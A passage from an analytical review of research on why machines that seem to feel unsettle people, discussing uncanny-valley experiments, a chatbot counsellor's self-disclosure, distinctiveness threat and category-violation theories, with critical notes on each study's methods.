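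The conversations also differed. Stein and Ohler used an emotional one, while Ratajczyk's participants tried to guess which animal the character had in mind, which gives an AI little chance to show any feelings. At the end, the experimenter asked participants whether they thought they had played with a human or an AI, and excluded five who hadn't believed the story about another player. The experimenter didn't ask whether people in the AI groups believed the AI had feelings, so some may have accepted that they were playing with an AI but dismissed the claims about its empathy.

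Ratajczyk and his colleagues suggest that signs of feeling are eerie only when they conflict with what people expect. The likability ratings loosely fit this idea. Participants liked the robot more when an AI supposedly controlled it and the human character more when a person supposedly did, and they found the behaviour of these matching pairs more realistic. However, no two groups differed significantly when compared directly. Eeriness ratings showed no such pattern, so the experiment gives some evidence that mismatches make a character less likable but none that they make it eerier.

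The physical measurements show no sign that the AI alarmed people. Their hearts beat faster when they thought they were playing against another person. Their skin also responded most strongly to the character's remarks when it looked human and they thought a person controlled it. But this may have been ordinary social excitement rather than unease. The statistical test of the skin responses also seems to overstate the certainty of the result, because its degrees of freedom imply that it treated about 610 reactions from 112 people as if each had come from a different person.

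### Appearance without a story about feelings

People often find robots creepy without anyone suggesting that the robots have feelings. For another part of his dissertation, Ratajczyk used software to analyse the emotional language in more than 220,000 YouTube comments about robots. Overall, commenters used words such as "scary" and "creepy" more often as robots became more humanlike, and only facial features produced anything shaped like a valley. The comments are useful because nobody had asked these people about minds or given them a questionnaire. But people who choose to comment on a robot video may have stronger reactions than most viewers, and we can't tell from a word like "creepy" whether the writer was thinking about the robot's face or the mind it might have.

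He also had people meet four characters, ranging from clearly robotic to clearly human, in a virtual café. Some wore a headset and others used an ordinary screen. A moderately humanlike character was the eeriest in both cases. If the display matters so little, experiments with pictures may be a better guide to real encounters than one might expect, although neither group met a physical robot.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) reports how creepy people found pictured robots and how much mind they saw in them. Robot 4 was the creepiest, and people credited it with almost as much mind as the human, which fits Gray and Wegner's account. Robot 3 doesn't fit, because it was creepier than Robots 1 and 2 although people credited all three with about the same amount of mind. Something other than perceived mind must have made Robot 3 creepier, unless the robots differed in perceived experience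 and the combined mind score didn't show it. These ratings were only a check on the pictures before the main experiment, which was about moral decisions, so they weren't designed to explain why some robots are creepier than others.

A face can also make people see more mind in a robot and like it better. In *Robots with Display Screens* (2013), people saw "more mind and a better personality" in a robot whose screen showed a more humanlike face. A robot with a good personality can still seem eerie, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally dislike a machine once they see a mind in it.

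### Voice assistants that seem to feel

Zhao, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Does the Uncanny Valley Effect Exist When Voice Assistants Have Minds*, found an effect of perceived feeling even when the machine had a visible form. They varied whether a voice assistant had agency, whether it had experience, and whether it looked human or like a machine. Experience affected how eerie, human and attractive the assistant seemed, while agency had no overall effect. Because of the eeriness, they advise designers to be cautious about giving assistants humanlike emotions.

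This matches the pattern that Gray and Wegner reported for the supercomputer, but the experiment had only 34 participants. The three variables make eight versions of the assistant, which would leave about four people per version if each person judged only one, so participants probably judged several. That gives a small experiment more statistical power, but it also lets people see what the researchers are varying, and some may adjust their answers to what they think the researchers expect. Even if everyone rated every version, an experiment with 34 people would reliably detect an effect of agency only if it were about half a standard deviation or more. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that experience matters and very weak evidence that agency doesn't.

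Zhao and colleagues' results also differ from Ratajczyk's on the effect of a human appearance. Their humanlike assistants were eerier than the machinelike ones, whereas his human character was less eerie than the robot. Mori's curve allows for both results, because making a figure more humanlike can move it into the valley or out of it. Ratajczyk deliberately chose a robot of a type that earlier research had found uncanny. His participants rated its resemblance to a human at 2.4 out of 5, and the human character's at 3.7. So even if appearance matters a great deal, making a machine look more human could increase or reduce the unease, depending on how human it already looks.

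The voice assistants also show that people can find a machine eerie and still enjoy it. Those that seemed more human were eerier and more attractive. Attractiveness went with pleasure and arousal, while eeriness had no direct effect on either. Designers would have reached opposite conclusions about humanlike assistants depending on whether they asked only about eeriness or only about enjoyment.

### Figures that seem to feel too little

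Some humanlike figures are unsettling because they seem to lack feelings. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* (2024) describes an experiment by Tinwell and colleagues in which people found virtual characters most uncanny when the upper part of the face didn't move. How psychopathic a character seemed strongly predicted how uncanny people found it. A smile that doesn't reach the eyes may suggest that someone is hiding something or feels nothing. Gray and Wegner found something similar with the man who could feel neither pain nor fear. Because Tinwell's characters were artificial, the experiment also suggests that people don't simply want machines to have no feelings.

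One possible explanation is that people did not treat the characters as machines in the first place. The review describes a dehumanisation theory, in which people spontaneously take a humanlike figure for a person. They first attribute a mind to an android, then dehumanise it. That is, they notice that it lacks qualities that make a person human, and stop attributing a mind to it. If so, an android's face should look most alive at first glance and less alive as people keep looking. On this theory, people become uncomfortable when they stop seeing feelings in the machine, whereas Gray and Wegner's account is that the discomfort comes when they start to see them.

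Some evidence seems to contradict the dehumanisation theory, which says that figures become eerie when people stop seeing a mind in them. Jang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers made humanoid robots less uncanny by removing their apparent capacity for feelings, as Gray and Wegner would predict.

The order of events may explain the difference. People who learn early on that a robot feels nothing may never believe it has a mind, while people who mistake an android for a person and then notice its dead eyes have to revise that belief. This is only a guess about how the findings fit together, but researchers could test it by varying when people learn that the robot has no feelings.

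Even if the dehumanisation theory is right about androids, it can't explain people's reaction to the Delta-Cray, because nobody mistook the faceless supercomputer for a person and then changed their mind. That reaction would need a separate explanation, which supports MacDorman's suspicion that the reaction to a description and the reaction to a figure are different phenomena.

### A counsellor that confides in its client

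Chatbots are a useful test because they can describe feelings in the first person, so researchers don't have to do it for them. In June 2022, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Its output had described a fear of being turned off and compared this to dying. Jang and colleagues describe the public's reaction as a mix of fascination and unease, and they designed an experiment to find out how deeply a chatbot can talk about feelings before people are put off.

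In one study, Korean university students had a text session with an AI counsellor named Cure about academic stress, relationships and time management. They saw either a photograph of a woman or an image of a faceless robotic device next to the messages. Cure's messages were scripted and the students chose from prewritten replies, so everyone in a group read the same words.

Cure gave the same information in all three versions but confided to a different degree. In the first, it presented the information as fact. In the second, it recounted a painful experience someone had told it about during its work. In the third, it described the experience as its own and expressed the feelings that went with it. A separate check with 41 adults confirmed that people credited Cure with more capacity for experience in each successive version.

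The table shows average intimacy, or how close students felt to Cure, on a scale from 1 to 7. Jang and colleagues adjusted these averages for how much mind the students had attributed to AI counsellors beforehand.

| What Cure disclosed | Capacity for experience (separate check) | Intimacy: robotic device | Intimacy: woman's photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 3.24 | 3.25 | 2.90 |
| Someone else's painful experience | 3.78 | 4.21 | 3.35 |
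| A painful experience of its own | 4.34 | 3.45 | 4.11 |

When Cure looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it told someone else's painful story, and less close if it claimed the pain as its own. But when Cure had a woman's photograph, they felt closest if it claimed the pain as its own. Trust followed a similar but weaker pattern. The students didn't judge the deeper confessions less appropriate, so a counsellor oversharing at a first meeting apparently doesn't fully explain the loss of closeness.

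Jang and colleagues compare the machine-looking counsellor's results to an uncanny valley, but the evidence for an aversion is weak. They didn't measure eeriness or discomfort. Students rated the counsellor that claimed its own pain less favourably than the one that told someone else's story, but they didn't feel more distant from it than from the one that gave only facts. It scored 3.45 for intimacy and the factual one scored 3.25, a difference that was not significant.

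The high point also depends on a group that lost many people to exclusions. Of the 214 students who passed an attention check, 52 were in the group that saw the robotic device and read someone else's story. Jang and colleagues excluded 21 of those 52 because an unusual number of responses had arrived in a short time and differed from the rest of the sample. That reason is sensible, but they hadn't registered the analysis in advance, and they describe the shape of the pattern as exploratory. The fall from 4.21 to 3.45 needs to be replicated before it is treated as established.

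There is also a simpler explanation for the fall: the students may have felt less close to Cure because they thought it was lying or reciting a script. A counselling program could plausibly have heard a client's painful story, but most people would not believe a faceless device that said it had been hurt itself. Jang and colleagues say that future research should measure perceived deception. If perceived deception turns out to be the cause, the students were objecting to a machine they thought was pretending to feel, and we can infer little from their reaction about how they would treat a machine that really did feel.

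The results for the photograph are harder to reconcile with a general aversion to machines with feelings. The counsellor with a human face claimed the deepest feelings, and students felt closest to it. Some may have responded to the woman in the picture almost as they would to a person, even though they knew Cure was an AI. Jang and colleagues worry about the ethics of this, because a human face could make simulated feelings more believable to people who come to a chatbot for help.

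Other studies of chatbots have had mixed results. Jang and colleagues cite one in which a chatbot that disclosed things about itself led users to share deeper thoughts and emotions over time, and another in which deep disclosure failed to create intimacy and unsettled some users. They also cite experiments in which chatbots with humanlike avatars caused more discomfort, although in their own experiment the photograph made a confession more welcome. It remains unclear from these results how people respond to faceless chatbots, the most common kind, because Jang and colleagues gave Cure an image in every version.

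### Which kind of evidence bears on successors

People in several countries have reported more unease when they read about a machine with feelings. When people see or talk to such a machine, its supposed feelings have made it seem eerier in some experiments, made no clear difference in another, and even made people feel closer to it. The measures vary too much and the samples are too small to establish how an encounter usually affects people.

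A person judging whether machines could acceptably succeed humanity has only a description to go on, like someone reading about the Delta-Cray, because no such successor exists. The reading experiments are therefore the better guide to what people would say about succession now, but a poor guide to how people would react to machines with feelings that they had met or lived alongside. A successor might also lack a body or a face, in which case the reaction to the bare idea could last longer than it does with robots that people can see.

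## Threat to human distinctiveness as the explanation

People may dislike a machine that seems to feel because they thought feeling set humans apart. Psychologists call this a distinctiveness threat, the sense that a valued difference between one's own group and another group is disappearing. On this explanation, the Delta-Cray supercomputer unsettled people who read about it because its hunger and fear made being human seem less special, even if the computer could do them no harm.

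### How similarity becomes a threat

The explanation comes from social identity theory, an account of relations between human groups. According to the theory, people value the groups they belong to and draw some of their self-respect from them. They value a group partly for the traits that set it apart. If another group acquires one of those traits, the boundary between the groups blurs, and members try to restore the difference. They may belittle the other group, keep their distance from it, or decide that a different trait makes their own group special.

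Suppose a town is proud of having the only university in its region, and then a neighbouring town opens one. Residents might call the new university second-rate or refuse to deal with it. They might also decide that their cathedral had always been what made their town special. Even if the new university takes no students or money from the town, the town has lost the distinction of having the only one.

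The theory's claim about self-respect is less secure than the rest. In *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations*, Rivera, Vu and Backstrom (2024) explain the proposed motive, which is that people favour their own group because a favourable difference from other groups raises their self-esteem. But they describe mixed results from Rubin and Hewstone's 1998 review, which examined whether low self-esteem makes people favour their group more and whether doing so then raises self-esteem.

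Researchers also disagree about when people push another group away. The "reactive distinctiveness" hypothesis is that they do so when the other group becomes too similar to their own. The related self-categorisation theory predicts the opposite, that people distinguish most sharply between groups that are already clearly different. Jetten, Spears and Postmes (2004) tested the reactive distinctiveness hypothesis in a meta-analysis, *Intergroup distinctiveness and differentiation*, looking separately at how people treat another group and how they judge it.

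Jetten, Spears and Manstead (1998), in *Defining dimensions of distinctiveness*, combined the two ideas by predicting that people favour their own group most when the other group is moderately distinct, similar enough to be a rival but different enough to count as a separate group. For robots, this would produce something like Mori's curve. An industrial arm would be too different from a human to threaten human distinctiveness, and a robot that nobody could tell from a human would no longer seem to belong to another group.

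Applying this to machines requires assuming that people treat them as a group to compare themselves with. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten defend this assumption in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016). They cite research in which people spontaneously compared humans with machines to work out what is essentially human, and Kaplan's suggestion that people stopped thinking of chess as a typically human skill once machines could play it.

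One objection is that hunger and fear don't set humans apart, since dogs have them too and nobody finds a frightened dog uncanny. The theory can answer this if what counts as distinctive depends on what humans are being compared with. Ferrari and colleagues use psychologist Nick Haslam's distinction between traits that separate humans from machines and traits that separate humans from other animals. Fear is one of the traits that separate humans from machines, so a computer with feelings would threaten that difference, while a dog does not.

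### Robots that people could mistake for humans

Ferrari and colleagues tested the theory with pictures of real robots. In their first study, 182 adults each saw one robot: a machine with no human features (such as a four-legged robot used at the Fukushima nuclear plant), a humanoid with a head and limbs but visible machinery, or an android built to look exactly like a person. In the second study, 51 students at the University of Trento, 49 of them women, judged all three types.

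Participants rated how much damage the robot might do to humans and their identity. In the second study, they also rated how much it blurred the boundary between humans and machines. The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Type of robot | First study: damage | First study: capacity to feel | Second study: blurs the boundary | Second study: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 2.19 | 1.35 | 1.73 | 2.78 |
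| Humanoid | 2.62 | 1.80 | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Android | 3.23 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 4.16 |

In the first study, the difference in perceived damage between androids and mechanical robots has a Cohen's *d* of about 0.74, the same as for the robot Ellix in the American sample. But most of these averages are below 4, the point at which people neither agree nor disagree. The one exception, 4.16, can't be distinguished from 4 with 51 students. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that people on average expected androids to have a negative impact on humans, but the data support only the weaker claim that people worried more about androids than about other robots.

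Ferrari and colleagues then asked whether the androids' human looks accounted for this difference. They numbered the types 0, 1 and 2, from mechanical to android, and divided the total effect of robot type on perceived damage into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.51}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{1.84 \times 0.39}_{\text{through human looks}} + \text{remainder}$$

Each step up in type raised ratings of human appearance by 1.84 points, and each extra point of human appearance went with 0.39 points more perceived damage. The product, about 0.71, is larger than the total effect, so the remaining effect must be about −0.20, although Ferrari and colleagues print it without the minus sign. This remaining effect was not significant, so human looks could account for the whole difference.

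One of the three questions this analysis used to measure looks was whether the robot "looks too much like a human", which is already a complaint. People who objected to androids for any reason would tend to agree with it, which would inflate the link between looks and perceived damage.

The first study also counts against using this theory to explain the uncanny valley of mind. Participants thought androids were more able to feel than other robots, but those ratings did not explain why they thought androids were more damaging. The test was weak because even the androids scored only 2.39 out of 7 for the capacity to feel, and a photograph gives people little reason to think that a robot can suffer.

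The second study tested the theory more directly because students rated how much the robots blurred the boundary. When Ferrari and colleagues took those ratings into account, the test statistic for robot type fell from 55.5 to 14.8, so the blurring could explain much of the androids' effect on perceived damage, but not all of it. However, the same students rated both blurring and damage, minutes apart. Someone who already feared androids might have agreed that they blur the boundary simply because it sounded like a criticism.

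Müller, Gao, Nijssen and colleagues (2021), in *I, Robot*, repeated the test three times with students recruited through Radboud University in the Netherlands. The studies had 55, 60 and 67 participants, mostly women aged about 19, who each rated 12 robots. In all three studies, the blurring of the boundary accounted for the differences in perceived damage, and how human the robots looked accounted for most of the differences in blurring.

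The results for mind were much less consistent. In two of the studies, Müller and colleagues tested whether perceived experience or agency explained why some robots blurred the boundary more than others. Only four of their 12 tests were significant, three of them in the last study. The researchers offer several explanations, including that people looking at pictures may not have imagined that the robots had minds.

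But participants who saw more mind in a robot tended to think it more damaging. Müller and colleagues calculated 12 such correlations, and all were positive, from 0.13 to 0.49, although only seven were significant. Part of this may reflect some participants' habit of choosing high numbers on every scale. If the rest is real, people associate a robot's mind with damage to humans, but for reasons that have little to do with the boundary between humans and machines.

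Ferrari and colleagues compare an android to an impostor, someone who claims to belong to a group but doesn't. They cite research in which gay participants thought that a straight man who pretended to be gay blurred the boundaries of their group. The comparison makes sense for an android that someone could mistake for a person, but not for the Delta-Cray, which was openly a computer. The best-replicated evidence for distinctiveness threat is about human looks, which the Delta-Cray didn't have.

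Even in appearance, similarity to humans doesn't always lead people to reject a robot. Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2016) cite research in which people vandalised humanlike robots less than machinelike ones and treated them less harshly. This is compatible with a threat to human identity, because people may be gentle with one robot and still dislike the idea of a society full of them. But it shows that the questionnaires measure only part of how people respond.

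### Whether people fear for their identity or their safety

People also have more ordinary reasons to fear robots. Realistic threats include dangers to jobs, resources, safety and control. A person may worry that a robot will take her job without caring whether humans are unique, or dislike the idea of a robot that loves while thinking it perfectly safe.

Ferrari and colleagues did not separate the two. Their measure of damage had four statements:

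- the robot seems to lessen the value of human existence
- it could damage relations between people
- it could easily serve evil purposes
- robots like it will soon control humans

Only the statement about the value of human existence is clearly about identity, and the last two are about danger. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this and report that answers to the four statements were highly correlated and followed the same pattern. The fears may be linked in people's minds, or participants may have expressed a general dislike of androids whatever they were asked.

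Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, measured the two threats separately, as Yogeeswaran and colleagues had done in an experiment with androids and humanoids. People in the United States watched a video of robots doing various tasks. Some learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group thought robots posed more of both kinds of threat, had more negative attitudes towards them and was more opposed to robotics research.

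Both threats helped to explain the attitudes and the opposition to research, but the realistic threat was often the stronger of the two. This is the most direct comparison between them, and it suggests that the threat to identity matters less. But the design may have made that result more likely. A robot that can disregard commands is by definition one that people may fail to control, so the description gave participants a reason to fear for their safety. It gave them less reason to see a threat to human distinctiveness, because the robots had independence but no feelings.

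But a realistic threat can't easily explain the results of the supercomputer experiment. If readers had mainly feared danger, the Delta-Cray that acted on its own should have unsettled them more than the one that could feel, but it unsettled them less.

Distinctiveness threat can explain why the feeling computer unsettled people. It less easily explains why the planning computer did not, because Gray and Wegner's side study found agency to be about as distinctively human as experience. A supporter of the theory has to add that people care more about feeling remaining unique to humans than about planning remaining so.

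Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, looked at the two threats in a virtual-reality laboratory. They invited 125 people to interact with a virtual character that supposedly embodied a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. They proposed a path model, a set of linked equations that in outline has this form:

$$T = a_1 C + a_2 U + e_1, \qquad A = bT + e_2$$

*T* is how threatened a person felt, *C* is concern about controlling the situation, *U* is the strength of the person's beliefs about human uniqueness, *A* is aversion to the system, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are unexplained variation. Both *C* and *U* predicted *T*, and *T* predicted *A*. People may therefore feel threatened both because they are concerned about control and because they believe humans are unique.

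The model combines both reasons into a single feeling of threat, so it doesn't show which one a threatened person had in mind. The links are also correlations. Many people would be uncomfortable with any stranger, human or machine, assessing their personality, and this discomfort could have raised both their concern about control and their dislike of the system.

Some reactions are hard to assign to either kind of threat. Ferrari and colleagues cite a survey by Enz and colleagues in which people responded negatively to scenarios where robots had the same rights as humans, such as citizenship, or worked as schoolteachers. A robot teacher threatens jobs, but a robot citizen could threaten either humans' special status or their political power. People asked about a machine successor could likewise object to losing control, losing status, or both.

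### Changing the definition of human

The theory also predicts that when one trait no longer sets humans apart, people will put more weight on another distinctive trait. The experimental evidence for this is stronger than the evidence about androids. In a preliminary study for *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020) found that an AI's defeat of a human champion at the board game Go threatened people's sense that humans are rational and refined.

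Cha and colleagues then reminded some participants, but not others, of comparisons between humans and machines. In one study, reminded participants were more likely to see traits such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human. In two further studies, they were more likely to think humans superior to machines in such traits. In the last study, people who thought humans were becoming less distinctive in the threatened traits valued the other traits more. Social identity theorists call this social creativity, because the group keeps its high standing by changing the traits on which it competes.

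Santoro and Monin (2023) found a similar change in five studies with 5,111 people and called it the "AI Effect". According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. People saw only a small gap between humans and AI for ten of them, including logic, language and memory, but a large gap for the other ten, including having beliefs, being moral, having desires, and feeling happiness and love.

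In the main test, Santoro and Monin gave about 800 people an article to read. Half read about advances in AI and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that AI supposedly lacked. In a later study, merely mentioning that AI was advancing had the same effect.

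Santoro and Monin had also expected people to see logic and language as less essential, but they didn't, so the result fits only half of the usual picture of people moving the goalposts. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a shift as small as 0.2 standard deviations. The finding therefore shows that people's views changed, but the change may have been small.

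The effect might not involve a threat. People who have just read about motorcycles may rate pedals as more essential to a bicycle than people who have read about trees do, because pedals distinguish bicycles from motorcycles. Reading about AI could similarly draw attention to what distinguishes humans from it. Santoro and Monin tested whether their result came from treating a nonhuman thing as human, and whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. To separate threat from simple contrast, researchers would also need to show that the effect is stronger in people who feel more threatened. The last study by Cha and colleagues comes closer to this because it linked the change to a perceived loss of distinctiveness.

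If people do respond to AI this way, that would help explain why a machine with feelings is more unsettling than one that plans. Computers had beaten people at chess and arithmetic long before 2012, and people may have responded by deciding that feeling is what makes someone human. A machine that feels would then threaten human distinctiveness more than one that plans, because people would already have stopped thinking of planning as distinctively human.

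If this extension of the theory is right, people should value feeling more as AI gets better at reasoning and language, and machines that seem to feel should unsettle them more. The existing experiments show no such increase. The effect was smaller in the samples that Grundke and colleagues reported in 2024 than in the supercomputer experiment of 2012, but the participants and descriptions differed too much for a fair comparison. Researchers could test the prediction by repeating the same experiment every few years.

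People can also respond to humanlike machines by lowering their view of humans. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI induced dehumanization*, call this assimilation, because people's view of humans moves towards their view of machines. According to LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, people who see AI as emotionally and socially humanlike may start to treat real people more like machines and think them less deserving of care and respect. Social identity theory would predict the opposite, since people who defend humans' special status should rate other humans more highly.

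Neither Cha and colleagues nor Santoro and Monin set out to measure eeriness, so their experiments don't show that people who revise their idea of humanity also recoil from machines. Revising it might even make people calmer. Someone who decides that love is what matters about being human has no need to resent a computer for being good at logic, though it is harder to find reassurance this way when a machine also seems to love.

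### Who feels the aversion

If a threat to human distinctiveness causes the aversion, people who care most about human distinctiveness should feel it most. Ratajczyk, Dakowski and Łupkowski found some support for this in a study of 94 people. Participants who believed more strongly in human uniqueness tended to find the most uncanny of several characters eerier. A correlation from a sample of this size has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the link could be much weaker or stronger than the one they observed.

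Ferrari and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2015 correlational study by MacDorman and Entezari. In an American sample, people who thought of humans and robots as mutually exclusive categories found androids eerier and felt less warmth towards them. But this doesn't show that those people felt their status was at risk. Someone can keep two categories strictly apart without being proud to belong to either. The aversion may instead be a reaction to a category violation, in which people find something disturbing because it seems to belong to both categories.

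Two other traits did not have the effects the theory would suggest. Grundke and colleagues found that religious people did not respond more strongly to Ellix's mind, although few of their participants were very religious. Ferrari and colleagues gave the students in their second study the Humanity Esteem Scale, which measures how highly people think of humanity, and the scores did not change any of the results. This is close to a direct test, because people who think highly of humanity should feel most threatened by an android that blurs the line between humans and machines. However, 51 students were too few to detect anything but a large difference.

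Reactions to androids may also differ by culture. Ferrari and colleagues tested only Italians, and some researchers, including MacDorman, have suggested that Japanese people might accept androids more readily. The proposed reason is that East Asian cultures are more tolerant of things that cross category boundaries.

The studies that Ferrari and colleagues reviewed don't support a large difference between Japanese and European attitudes to robots. Kamide and colleagues showed videos of humanoids and androids to 900 Japanese people and analysed their spontaneous comments. Many feared that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots would threaten human relationships and identity. Japanese participants also found androids more threatening than humanoids, much as the Italians did. Surveys have found no substantial difference between Japanese and European people in general attitudes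 to robots, or in views on whether robots should look human.

This evidence makes it less likely that the fear of androids is only a Western idea. Most of it is about how robots look, so it is weaker evidence about machines that seem to feel. Two cultures could also give similar average answers for different reasons, for instance if people in one worried about control and people in the other about identity. The scale that Ferrari and colleagues used comes from Kamide and colleagues' work in Japan and measures both worries together, so it can't rule this out.

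The reaction may also depend on whether people have met an android. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which 24 people, most of them Austrian, interacted with Geminoid HI-1, an android built as a copy of a living person. Of their 70 comments, 45 included some positive feeling. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to talk to an android may be unusually curious. Still, the comments suggest that the threat people report when looking at a picture may not be their main reaction when they meet an android.

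### How much of the evidence is causal

Random assignment lets researchers draw causal conclusions only about what they varied. The table lists what they varied and measured in each study.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues | how humanlike the pictured robot looked | blurring of the boundary, perceived damage |
| Müller and colleagues | how humanlike the pictured robot looked | blurring of the boundary, perceived damage |
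| Złotowski and colleagues | whether robots could disregard commands | both threats, attitudes, opposition to research |
| Liebold and colleagues | nothing that bears on the model, which rests on correlations | concern about control, belief in uniqueness, aversion |
| Cha and colleagues | reminder of comparisons between humans and machines | which traits people value as human |
| Santoro and Monin | article about AI or trees | which traits people think essential to being human |

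By varying the robot, the experiments show that androids and disobedient robots make people feel more threatened. But an android differs from a mechanical robot in many ways besides its effect on human distinctiveness. For example, it may look ill or dead. The claim that the threat causes the aversion rests on correlations between people's answers to different questions.

Studies by Cha and colleagues and by Santoro and Monin came closer to varying the threat itself, but they measured people's idea of humanity. None of these studies both varied the threat and measured unease about a machine with feelings.

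Such an experiment could have some people read an article arguing that humans will always be unique, and others an article on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then read about Ellix, described either as having a mind or as a tool. If distinctiveness threat causes the aversion, describing Ellix as having a mind should increase unease less among people who read the article on human uniqueness. That article would have to avoid saying that robots are safe or can't really feel, because either claim could reduce unease without making anyone more confident that humans are special.

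## Category violation and expectation mismatch as the explanations

People can find a feeling machine disturbing without taking any pride in being human. They may think of machines and feeling beings as separate categories, so a machine that feels is a category violation because it seems to belong to both. Or they may be confident that machines don't feel, and become uneasy when one seems to. This conflict between what people expect a thing to be capable of and what it seems capable of is an expectation mismatch.

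The two explanations overlap because people base many of their expectations on categories. But a five-year-old who solves differential equations violates expectations without mixing categories, and a mule mixes the categories of horse and donkey but doesn't surprise anyone who has seen one.

### Doubt about whether a thing is alive

The category explanation is older than robotics. Jentsch's *On the Psychology of the Uncanny* (1906) traced the uncanny to a lack of orientation. He thought the most reliable cause of the feeling was "doubt as to whether an apparently living being really is animate", or doubt about whether a seemingly lifeless object is in fact animate.

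Jentsch was already separating eeriness from fear of danger in one of his examples. A traveller sits down on a tree trunk in an ancient forest and feels it move. He is terrified for as long as he doesn't know what is moving. Once he realises that the trunk is a giant snake, he starts to worry about getting hurt instead.

He also described the reverse case, in which a person seems mechanical. He thought epileptic fits disturb onlookers because a body that normally follows its owner's intentions suddenly looks like a complicated machine. His account therefore covers both machines that seem to feel and people who seem unable to, the two cases Gray and Wegner tested about a century later.

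Jentsch found wax figures harder to explain, because sensitive visitors still find them unpleasant after deciding that they are wax, when the doubt should be over. He suggested that small doubts return whenever the visitor notices a new detail, or that the memory of the first impression lingers. If the memory is responsible, people can remain uneasy after they stop being uncertain.

The Delta-Cray supercomputer is even harder for Jentsch to explain. He thought the doubt has to stay at the back of a person's mind. A novelist can make readers wonder whether a character is human or an automaton, but if the question becomes too prominent, readers will investigate it and the effect will disappear. Gray and Wegner's questionnaire made the question explicit. Participants knew that the Delta-Cray was a computer, and they rated it as clearly able to feel. Their unease probably did not come from doubt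 about which category it belonged to.

The category explanation can still hold if people are uneasy because they are sure the thing belongs to two categories they keep apart. Modern versions of the explanation differ on this point. In 2005, Ramey compared humanlike robots to heaps of sand, the standard example of the sorites paradox. No single grain turns a few grains into a heap, and no single humanlike feature seems to turn a machine into a person, so cases in the middle are hard to classify. Ramey's version attributes the unease to this uncertainty. Ferrey, Burleigh and Fenske proposed in 2015 that two categories compete when someone looks at a mixed figure, and that people come to dislike the figure because they have to suppress one of the categories. This conflict could continue even if people knew exactly what they were looking at.

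### The test with blended faces

Researchers can test the uncertainty version with faces. They use software to blend an artificial face into a real one in small steps, then ask people to sort each image as real or artificial and to rate how eerie it is. If *p* is the proportion of people who call an image real, a standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when people split evenly. If uncertainty causes eeriness, the images near an even split should be the eeriest.

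*Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) cites two studies in which the eeriest images were not always the hardest to categorise. One is "Uncanny but not confusing", a multisite study by Mathur and colleagues (2020). In the other, MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016) concluded that faces become eerier when some parts look more realistic than others, but not when people are less certain how to categorise them.

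MacDorman and Chattopadhyay found that making only the eyes and mouth less realistic, by 50% on average, raised eeriness by 0.26 standard deviations. Making the whole face 50% less realistic raised it by 0.72. The larger increase alone doesn't show that half-artificial faces are eerie because they are hard to classify. They could be eerier than real faces just because they look less real. To support the category uncertainty explanation, they would also have to be eerier than completely artificial faces.

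The result for eyes and mouths fits the other version better. A viewer may be certain that a character is computer-animated and still dislike seeing glassy eyes in lifelike skin. Moore expressed this idea in a simple model:

$$A = F - kT$$

In the model, *A* is a person's affinity for a thing, *F* is the thing's probability, *T* is the tension between its conflicting features, and *k* is the person's sensitivity to that tension. Because *F* and *T* are separate, a thing can be rare without being contradictory. For example, an orchid that nobody has seen before has a low *F*, but its *T* may be zero.

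Chattopadhyay and MacDorman later replaced probability in the model with how familiar the thing seemed to people. The revised model worked for things shaped like humans or other animals, but not for plants or inanimate objects. The category explanation therefore has to account for why conflicting features disturb people in some things but not in others.

Studies using blended faces have not settled the debate. Kawabe and colleagues objected in 2017 that people may avoid a face because they place it in an unfamiliar category, much as they are wary of strangers, which would make novelty the cause. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay disputed this in a reply the same year.

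### Nine theories and one set of pictures

Diel and MacDorman recruited 136 people online to compare many theories in a single experiment. Each person rated 50 greyscale pictures of ten types. Some pictures used the Thatcher illusion, in which an upright face looks grotesque because its eyes and mouth are upside down. The researchers also inverted the eyes and mouths of cats and the doors and windows of houses. Other pictures showed greebles, computer-generated objects that resemble nothing familiar.

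Eeriness was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100. The table shows how much eerier each type was than its comparison, and whether Diel and MacDorman counted the result as one that category uncertainty predicts.

| Pictures | Compared with | Extra eeriness | Counted as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces, eyes and mouth inverted | normal human faces | 49.1 | yes |
| Cats' faces, eyes and mouth inverted | normal cats' faces | 30.9 | yes |
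| Houses, door and windows inverted | normal houses | 13.0 | yes |
| Human faces with distorted proportions | normal human faces | 55.1 | no |
| People with severe facial disfigurement | normal human faces | 52.5 | no |
| Diseased body parts | normal human faces | 41.5 | no |
| Greebles | humans, cats and houses | 26.7 | no |

Two further results were that inversion affected human faces more than cats' faces, and cats' faces more than houses. Category uncertainty predicted only three of the nine results. A narrower version, limited to important boundaries such as human and nonhuman or living and nonliving, predicted five. Two theories predicted eight each, the most of any. The first is that people find a thing eerie when its parts depart from a familiar arrangement, and the second is that they find it eerie when it is very unusual for its kind, and more so the more human it looks.

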